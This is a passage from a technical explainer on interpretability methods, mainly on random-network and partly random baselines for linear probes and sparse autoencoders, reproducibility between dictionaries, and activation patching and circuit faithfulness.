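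We add one to the numerator and denominator because, under the null hypothesis, the trained network is just another draw. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of coming first. Without the added ones, a researcher whose network came first would report p = 0, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

The test is valid for any number of random networks B, but a small B limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so the trained network has to outscore all of them to be significant at the 0.05 level. Many papers use only one random network, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/2. Testing several layers requires more random networks. For 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach.

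The same procedure works for other methods if the researcher replaces probe accuracy with a suitable score, such as how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the network's behavior.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each.

Linear probes used BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence, to predict whether sentences from movie reviews were positive. There were 1,000 sentences, and the probes were tested on ones they hadn't seen in training. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on BERT with random weights.

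In the second test, probes predicted parts of speech from the activation at each token in 500 sentences. Probes on every layer again beat a simple baseline, here always choosing the most common tag. Only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

The third task uses Pythia-160m, a small language model, to reexamine a well-known claim by Gurnee and Tegmark. They claimed that language models contain a kind of map of the world, because a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any processing, and only the layers above were random. The probe's score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and always predicting the average location scores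 0.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which is about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the model's layers learned something about geography, but much of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

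A standard deviation here measures how much the scores vary between random networks. If they hardly vary, even a small improvement will equal many standard deviations. Researchers should therefore also report the improvement in R², because "25 standard deviations" sounds like a much bigger difference than it is.

If a probe beats random guessing, the activations contain some information about the property. If it also beats probes on random networks, training has made that information easier to read. Many papers show only that a probe beats guessing, but discuss the result as though they had also shown this effect of training.

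A trained network that fails to beat a random one may still contain the information being tested for. On sentiment, BERT's advantage over the random network grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant, so the result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. For parts of speech, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already available from the tokens and survives the random layers.

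### Why a random network isn't pure noise

A probe can predict sentiment from random vectors because each word always gets the same vector, so the probe can learn which vectors go with which sentiment.

Consider a sentence of n words, in which word w has the random vector e_w. Ignore the layers above and average the vectors to get x. A linear probe with weights v then calculates

v·x = (v·e₁ + v·e₂ + … + v·eₙ) / n

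Each word contributes a fixed amount, v·e_w. Training can adjust v to make this amount positive for "superb" and negative for "dull". BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, enough to set the amounts for several hundred words independently. The probe in effect counts words. Random layers above the embeddings blur this information but don't erase it, since they tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

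*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for features, then repeated the search on untrained versions. Average scores were between 0.60 and 0.68 on the untrained networks and between 0.76 and 0.84 on the trained ones, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the untrained networks' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings, which persist through random layers. In one of the three untrained models, 11 of 175 concepts passed the paper's threshold for a discoverable feature. Comparing the trained scores only with chance would therefore overstate what training contributed.

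A network's architecture also produces patterns without any training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested small untrained transformers on random sequences of tokens and recorded which token each network predicted next. The most frequently predicted token came up 58.5 times more often than in the random baseline. Without a bias, the predictions would be spread evenly over the vocabulary.

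Trained and random networks may still differ in ways that an average doesn't show. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studied a signal that distinguishes text a model has memorized from other text. Averaged across layers, the signal was 0.188 in an untrained version of Pythia-70M and 0.323 in the trained model. But it was strongest at the first layer of the untrained network and had vanished by the sixth, whereas in the trained network it peaked at the fourth layer, at 0.643. The untrained baseline therefore accounts for most of the trained model's average signal, but not for its signal in the later layers.

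### Choosing a null model

"Random" can mean many things, and each null model removes something different. These are the main options:

| Null model | What stays the same | What it means if the trained network does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | architecture and input | training contributed something, perhaps only better embeddings |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | architecture, input and embeddings | the layers above the embeddings learned something relevant |
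| Random rotation of the activations | all the information in the activations | individual neurons have a special role |
| Shuffled labels | the trained network and its activations | the activations are related to the labels |
| An early checkpoint | architecture, input and whatever the network learned early on | the structure developed later in training |

A fully randomized network would be too weak a baseline for the claim that a language model contains a world map, because learned embeddings for "Lyon" and "Marseille" are bound to be similar. A fairer baseline keeps the learned embeddings and randomizes the other weights. Full randomization is better for testing whether the model learned anything about geography, embeddings included.

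Shuffled labels are the easiest to beat. If a probe can find word identity in the activations, it will do better on real labels than on shuffled ones whether or not the network is trained. The comparison mainly rules out chance and overfitting. Researchers can make it stricter by restricting the shuffle. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies how categories of words emerge during training, shuffled labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting those. (This is different from the label shuffling of Adebayo and colleagues, who retrained the whole network on the wrong labels.)

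Randomly rotating a layer's activations can test whether individual neurons are special or whether almost any direction in activation space would seem to match a concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied this test to a layer of 256 units in a network trained to recognize scenes. They counted how many distinct visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, matched at least one unit. After a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256, the count fell by 80%.

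The rotation destroyed no information. If x is the original activation and Q is the rotation, a later layer can recover x from Qx by rotating back, so the network's output need not change. The matches must therefore have depended on the particular axes that the network uses. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that the effect of rotation depends on the activation function, which transforms each neuron's value separately. In networks modified to have no activation function at the layer in question, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable neurons.

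For the same reason, rotation is useless as a baseline for a linear probe. For any rotation Q, a probe with weights v on x gives exactly the same outputs as one with weights Qv on Qx, so the two score the same whatever the network has learned. Other controls are equally uninformative because they leave the probe no information to use. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes one in which the probe reads the embedding of a token that is identical in every example, so it scores exactly 0.5 by construction. The paper warns that a control that cannot fail should never count as evidence on its own.

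Random weights may also be larger or smaller than trained ones, so the activations can differ in ways unrelated to the claim. One solution is to shuffle the trained weights, which keeps their values but changes their arrangement. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested whether language models plan their rhymes, found an effect in trained models that was absent from three networks with random weights and three with shuffled ones.

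Early checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, are closer to the finished network than randomized networks are. They are most informative when a structure appears suddenly. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the finding that induction heads, the attention heads that continue patterns such as "ABABA", form abruptly early in training. Checkpoints from just before and just after that point were trained on nearly the same text, so a difference between them probably has to do with the formation of induction heads. But an early checkpoint may already contain part of the structure, in which case the comparison will understate what the model learned.

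Most of these comparisons are cheap. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining of the model, and neither does randomizing one block.

### Word vectors as a baseline

A random network can't show how much of a result comes from ordinary associations between words, because it hasn't learned any. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a baseline that has learned only these associations: static word embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear with. The vector for a name or a story is the average of its words' vectors, so word order and context don't affect it.

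On the places that Gurnee and Tegmark used, static vectors predicted the coordinates with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than Pythia-160m, reached about 0.88, while its embeddings alone reached 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. So the layers add a great deal in this larger model, though they add little in Pythia-160m.

They mostly add information about which country a place is in. Someone who knew only the country, and always guessed the average location of its places, would reach 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within a country, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitude and 0.23 with the true longitude. That is better than GloVe, at about 0.05, but still weak. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't settle whether language models have a model of the world.

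The same baseline is relevant to the emotion vectors in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues told the model not to name the emotion in its stories, so that the vectors would represent the concept and not the word. Because those stories are not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model wrote under the same instruction. Using averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing. A story about despair contains words that often occur near "despair", even if it avoids that word.

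This weakens the argument that the vectors must capture more than vocabulary, since they work on text that never names the emotion. It doesn't affect the steering experiments or the test in which only the dose of Tylenol changed. Averaged word vectors can't reproduce those results, and Barenholtz thinks such experiments are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

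## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can shuffle a probe's training labels to see how well it does without real ones, but a sparse autoencoder has no labels because it learns its dictionary from activations alone. Some researchers instead give the network random weights and train an ordinary autoencoder on its activations, to test whether the results depend on anything the network learned. Others keep the trained network and hold part of the autoencoder at random values, to test whether the results depend on what the autoencoder learned.

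### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five conditions:

| Condition | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
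| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Re-randomized | random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | trained |
| Control | trained | a new random vector every time a token appears |

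In the control, "cat" has a different vector each time it occurs. The activations therefore carry no information about the text, and a label should do no better than chance.

Heap and colleagues had a language model write labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder and then score those labels, mainly by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. They report the probability that the model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

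In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to the control on measures of reconstruction. In the smallest model, the random networks had lower label scores than the trained network, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On the smaller models, training the autoencoders on ten times as much text or changing the dictionary size made little difference.

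Random weights matched in magnitude to the trained weights gave results closer to the trained network's than the network's initial weights (step 0) did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weight magnitudes change a lot during training. A researcher who used only the step-0 network as a null model would have found a larger gap between it and the trained network, and might have credited all of that gap to learning.

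The label scores were also a poor guide to the quality of the autoencoder. One test on the 1-billion-parameter model used an autoencoder with only twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and only four could be active at once. It reconstructed activations clearly worse than a normal autoencoder did, but its labels scored about as well.

### Single-token latents

The latents from the random networks show why their labels did so well. One latent from a 6.9-billion-parameter network with random weights was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Others were active on "small" or "Christian". A random network still gives "Stark" the same starting vector every time, so an autoencoder can devote a latent to it. (The label for the "Stark" latent was about people or entities with authority over something, so even an easy latent can get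 a bad label.)

Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation across its top passages that falls on token t. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 for a latent active only on "Stark" and 3 for a latent equally active on eight tokens.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from early to later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. Entropy could therefore distinguish the trained networks from the random ones, which the label scores could not.

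A latent can have high entropy without being meaningful. The control's latents had high entropy at every layer because they responded to noise and their activity was scattered over many tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained network stood out because it had latents with both high entropy and good label scores. In the random networks, latents that covered more tokens tended to have worse label scores.

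An average hides this difference, as an invented example shows:

| | Latents for a single token | Other latents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 40%, scoring 0.95 | 60%, scoring 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Random network | 80%, scoring 0.95 | 20%, scoring 0.50 | 0.86 |

The random network has the higher average, although none of its other latents has a usable label.

Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders made much the same point when the study first appeared, arguing that the labeling pipeline explains part of the overlap because "active on this token" is the easiest kind of label to write and score. Later work supports the general complaint about pipelines. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four scoring methods on two models and found that the scores do not reliably reflect stable properties of the latents, because pipeline choices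 also affect the scores.

The reply is a good defense of sparse autoencoders but not of the average label score. If single-token latents can produce a high average, a high average is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only this, and they state that they are not arguing that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks.

### One-layer models and chess

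Trained networks did better than random ones in two earlier comparisons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained one autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and another on the same transformer with random weights. Many latents from the random version activated on single tokens, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. According to Heap and colleagues, label scores also distinguished the two networks well.

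This agrees with their own results for small models. The gap may narrow in larger models because their dictionaries are larger. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents for every number in the activation, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest Pythia model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary has room for a separate latent for every token. An autoencoder on a large random network could therefore fill its dictionary with these easy latents. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a study could give the small and large models dictionaries of the same size.

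In the other comparison, which used board games, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure about chess from a trained transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues answer that chess is very different from language. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and carries a lot of information about the meaning of the text, but useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

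That may be right, but it also suggests that chess is the better test. To know whether a knight is on a certain square, a network has to combine information from many moves, so a latent for the latest move isn't enough. A network with random weights preserves which tokens appeared but has not learned how to combine them. A null model that keeps token identity will do well on any test that can be passed using token identity alone, so researchers who want to show that a network learned something should test for properties that no single token reveals.

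### Do random networks preserve structure or create it?

A sparse autoencoder needs activations that are each close to a sum of a few directions. Random networks evidently produce such activations, and Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. Text may already have this structure, which random layers then preserve, or random layers may create it.

Preservation is easy to show for a layer that only multiplies by a matrix W. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the feature directions, z says how active each feature is (mostly zero), and ε is a little noise. The output is

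Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The output WDz has the same form as the input Dz, with the same sparse z and a new set of directions WD. An autoencoder could therefore find the input's features in the output.

Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. To test their effect, Heap and colleagues built artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. Autoencoders could reconstruct the structured data with much sparser activity than they needed for the noise. After both datasets had passed through a small random network, the structured data had only a slight advantage. The network seems to have created structure, since the noise should have stayed much harder to reconstruct if the network had only preserved existing structure. Word vectors and matching noise both became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random network, too.

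Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in a full transformer. Preservation seems much more likely to explain the labels, because structure that a network creates from noise has no connection with the words in a passage, so no label about those words could predict it. The control fits this explanation, since its token vectors were noise and its labels scored near chance. Its reconstructions also got worse in later layers, but this is weaker evidence about random networks because the control's weights were trained.

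### An artificial dictionary with 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder. They began with artificial data built from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of these features, with varying strengths. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

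An autoencoder can reconstruct data well even when most of the features it learns are wrong. When every feature was equally common, two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, each explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers believe they are in language models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. JumpReLU recovered 225 features (7%) and BatchTopK recovered 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common.

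The artificial task may have been too hard, because it has a realistic ratio of latents to dimensions but crowds the active features together much more than a real model does. Suppose every active feature has strength 1, and we detect a feature by taking the dot product of its true direction with the activation. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√100 = 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. About 40 inactive features would then reach 1 by accident, along with about 10 of the 20 active ones. With 160 active features out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes Korznikov and colleagues use for a real model, only about 5 inactive features would reach 1, along with about 80 active ones.

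However, the data did contain enough information to find many of the features, because another design, TopK, did far better. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of inputs and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent. With 20 latents active, the average was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for a fourth design, Matryoshka. With 100 active, TopK averaged 0.83 and the others between 0.38 and 0.50. The failure therefore depends on the sparse autoencoder's design and settings.

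### Three partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows the right dictionary for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three kinds whose training was restricted. In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, but its threshold and dictionary direction can change. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each dictionary direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

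They tested all of these on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 latents. Here are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, averaged over three training runs:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
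| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the latent (or five latents) whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. It then measures how well a probe on the chosen latent or latents predicts the property, where guessing scores 0.5.

The editing test takes a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

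No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matched the trained autoencoder on all three measures, although they describe the baselines as matching the trained autoencoders. Their summary compares the trained autoencoder with the best baseline on each measure: 0.90 against 0.87 for automated label scores, 0.72 against 0.69 for probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing.

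Picking the best baseline each time is fair when judging a measure, because a high score from even one partly random autoencoder makes that measure weak evidence of learned features. It does not justify concluding that training an autoencoder achieves nothing. Across two language models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs on each side, a real but modest difference can easily fail to reach significance, and Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found considerable noise in this benchmark suite even when the autoencoder stays the same.

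Some of the ties in the editing test are also weaker evidence than they appear. An edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact and never disturbs the others, so it scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.512 and its baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. All of them did about as well as an edit that does nothing, so the test could not have revealed an advantage from training. At layer 12, where editing worked, the trained autoencoder scored 0.720, well above 0.5, and the frozen decoder scored 0.554, only slightly above it.

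The soft-frozen decoder is the only baseline that matches the trained autoencoder at editing, and it also has the best label scores. How random it is therefore matters a great deal.

### How much can a direction learn at a cosine of 0.8?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that this baseline can learn almost nothing. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions. A latent in this baseline therefore has practically no chance of pointing exactly along the feature. They conclude that the baseline's good results must come from tiny adjustments to directions that are still essentially random.

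The probability is correct, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along a feature. Call the random start r, and let u be any direction perpendicular to it, with both of length 1. The constraint allows the latent to point along

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which also has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, as required, and its cosine with u is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to r, so training can give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Without training, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach about 0.09.

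A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a true feature would not count as recovering it in the artificial test, where the threshold was 0.8. But the latent is still much closer to that feature than a random direction would be, and many such latents together can reconstruct activations well.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table adds the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and the highest cosine that each limit allows with a direction perpendicular to the start:

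| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They emphasize that probing and editing results barely decline as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But going from 0.95 to fully frozen lowers explained variance by 0.26, more than all the earlier steps combined, and removes most of the ability to edit. A small amount of freedom to learn seems to account for much of the performance. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore better understood as an autoencoder with restricted learning than as a random one.

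Probing is different because it uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, and both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn. A latent's label also depends on when the latent is active. The frozen encoder is therefore the strictest of the three baselines for labels and probing, and it mostly does worse. Only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7. It had the lowest score for probing with one latent, but with five it scored slightly higher than the soft-frozen decoder.

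Even so, some of the frozen encoder's latents had sensible labels, such as "names of sports teams". A random direction can pick out a theme if texts on that theme have similar activations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested for BERT. Among 73,728 latents, a few will fit almost any common theme fairly well. A researcher who presents the best "deception" latent in a trained dictionary should run the same search on a frozen-encoder dictionary of the same size and compare the best latents from each.

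### Poor metrics or unreal features?

Concluding from these studies that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not real would go beyond the evidence, as the two versions of the Korznikov study show. Both are titled *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The preprint dated February 2026 concludes that sparse autoencoders in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 abstract concludes instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. It also specifies that three of the four designs did badly on the artificial data.

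The baselines support the narrower conclusion that if a trained and a partly random autoencoder get the same score, we can't use that score to tell which of them has found the network's features. Perhaps neither has, or perhaps the trained one has and the score doesn't reflect it.

TopK recovered features well on artificial data, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions were competitive with the fully trained one, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage comes from the simplicity of the artificial data and does not carry over to real models. It is equally possible that TopK does recover more of the real features and the metrics don't detect it. Deciding between these explanations would require a real network in which some of the features are known.

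A defender of sparse autoencoders might also say that latents were never supposed to match features one to one, and that groups of latents capture features instead. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label, steer and edit latents one at a time, so having latents that are meaningful only in groups would undermine most uses of the dictionary. They add that the baselines stayed within 3% to 8% of the trained autoencoder even when the probe could use five latents. Five is a small group, though, and at layer 12 the trained autoencoder's lead over the best baseline was larger with five latents (0.052) than with one (0.029).

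Because of these studies, researchers who cite good reconstruction, label scores and probing results as reasons to trust a dictionary now also have to show how much better it does than a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new design, repeating the comparison with several random seeds, and judging the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass-or-fail verdict. Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so the comparison is practical for models of this size.

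### Do two dictionaries agree more than random ones?

Another way to test a dictionary is to train a second autoencoder, with a different random initialization, on the same activations and see whether it learns the same directions. Researchers usually find each direction's highest cosine similarity with any direction in the other dictionary, then average these values. This average needs a baseline too, because the best match among thousands of directions will be fairly good by chance.

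When two dictionaries contain only random directions, the typical cosine similarity between a direction and its closest match in the other dictionary rises with dictionary size and falls with the number of dimensions. With 16,384 directions in each dictionary, the average would be about 0.34 in 128 dimensions but only about 0.08 in 2,304. A similarity of 0.35 would therefore be close to chance in 128 dimensions but well above it in 2,304.

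*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every similarity next to the value for random dictionaries. After short training, the reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between two dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement about when latents are active and what they do lagged behind.

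In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports that on a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and leveled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. On one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the similarity between well-trained dictionaries reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value across various dictionary sizes.

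The higher ratio doesn't mean that the Pythia dictionaries agreed more. In the small transformer, the random value was about 0.30, so even two identical dictionaries would have had a ratio of only about 3.3. Researchers should report both the similarity and the random value, because neither the ratio nor the similarity is enough alone.

Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 5% of training, one autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance (it would eventually explain 86%), while most of its directions had hardly changed from their random starts. They took this as support for the idea that autoencoders succeed without discovering new directions. But Liu found that two dictionaries keep becoming more alike long after reconstruction stops improving, so an early plateau in reconstruction may be a poor guide to what the directions will eventually become.

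Exceeding the random value is still an easy test to pass. Liu describes a case where resampling, a common procedure that gives new directions to latents that are never active, made similarity jump to 0.888 at epoch 10. Similarity then fell below the level of dictionaries trained without resampling. If resampling gives similar replacements in both runs, the dictionaries will agree for a while because of how the researcher trained them, and a comparison with random dictionaries can't detect this.

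Low similarity is also hard to interpret. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that don't recur can still reflect a small region of activation space that does. For instance, two autoencoders may find the same plane but divide it along different axes, so their directions disagree.

Comparing the effects of two latents is a more demanding test than comparing their directions. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed that of its closest match in another autoencoder, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed,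 depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. When the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

This looks like a clear win over a random baseline, but simple geometry nearly guarantees it. At the layer where Li removes the latents, the relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how similarly the latents are active across the image, and r is the ratio of their strengths. The best possible r is cρ, which leaves an error of 1 − (cρ)². To bring that down to 0.25, c must be at least 0.87, whereas the best match among several thousand random directions has a cosine of around 0.1. Later layers could change the error, but they would have to change it enormously for such a pair to pass.

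Li's other planned control is more informative. It uses autoencoders trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, so they can still learn which combinations of activation values vary most. In the two settings where Li tried this control, pairs rarely passed there either. This suggests that agreement between ordinary autoencoders depends on finer structure than the covariance. The activations of a randomly weighted DINOv2 might have such structure too, since they would still depend on the image. Until someone runs the test on a randomly weighted DINOv2, agreement between seeds is evidence that a latent reflects structure in the activations, but not that the network learned that structure.

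## Interventions and circuits: does causal evidence settle the matter?

To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. Probe accuracy, label scores and agreement between dictionaries can't show this.

### Why interventions are good evidence

An interpretability researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change a single number inside it the second time, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Neuroscientists have less control, because stimulating one part of a brain also disturbs the parts around it, and they can't replay the same moment without the stimulation.

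Interventions can also test precise predictions. If a model gets worse after a researcher switches off a component, we learn little about what the component does, because damage in many other places would have a similar effect. *Activation patching*, which swaps in an activation from another prompt, allows a more specific prediction, such as that the model's answer will change from "Paris" to "Rome". A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is unlikely to make that exact switch by accident.

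Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a good example. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". It predicts "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had traced how it does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name and send a signal about its position, and later heads use the signal to look at the other name and copy it. Makelov and colleagues searched for a single direction that carries the signal in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activations on two prompts, patching from a into b along v gives

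b + (v·a − v·b)v

which changes b only along v. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first. If the direction carries the signal, the model should now give the wrong name, and it did so 74.8% of the time. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that had played no part in the search. The direction was also similar to the one that most affects where the later heads look, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

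### Scores for algorithms and circuits

Researchers can use the same kind of swap to test an entire algorithm. Suppose a network sees four shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The hypothesis is that it works out separately whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The researcher picks the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair and copies them from one input to another:

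| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | circle, circle: match | square, star: no match | no |
| Input 2 | circle, star: no match | square, square: match | no |
| Input 1, with the first-pair result from input 2 | no match | no match | yes (predicted) |

Both inputs give "no" on their own, so a "yes" after the swap is good evidence for the hypothesis. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps whose outcome the hypothesis predicts. Guessing would score 50% here because there are only two answers.

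The network may spread the first-pair result over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to find the directions that make the swaps work best. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find their direction in GPT-2.

Circuits have a different score, *faithfulness*. It measures how well a circuit reproduces the network's behavior when the researcher ablates all the other components, removing their normal activations. The simplest version is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give the same answer.

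High scores on these measures mean that an explanation fits the interventions the researcher tried. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether other explanations fit too. They borrow the term *identifiability* from statistics to mean that only one explanation of the kind sought fits the available evidence.

### A network with a spare path

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that fails this condition. The input X is 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, both copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X, and either unit alone is enough to produce it. A circuit can contain A, B, both or neither, and the researcher sets any unit outside the circuit to zero. Changing such a unit doesn't affect the circuit's output, because the circuit doesn't include it.

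| | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | no | 0 | 0 |

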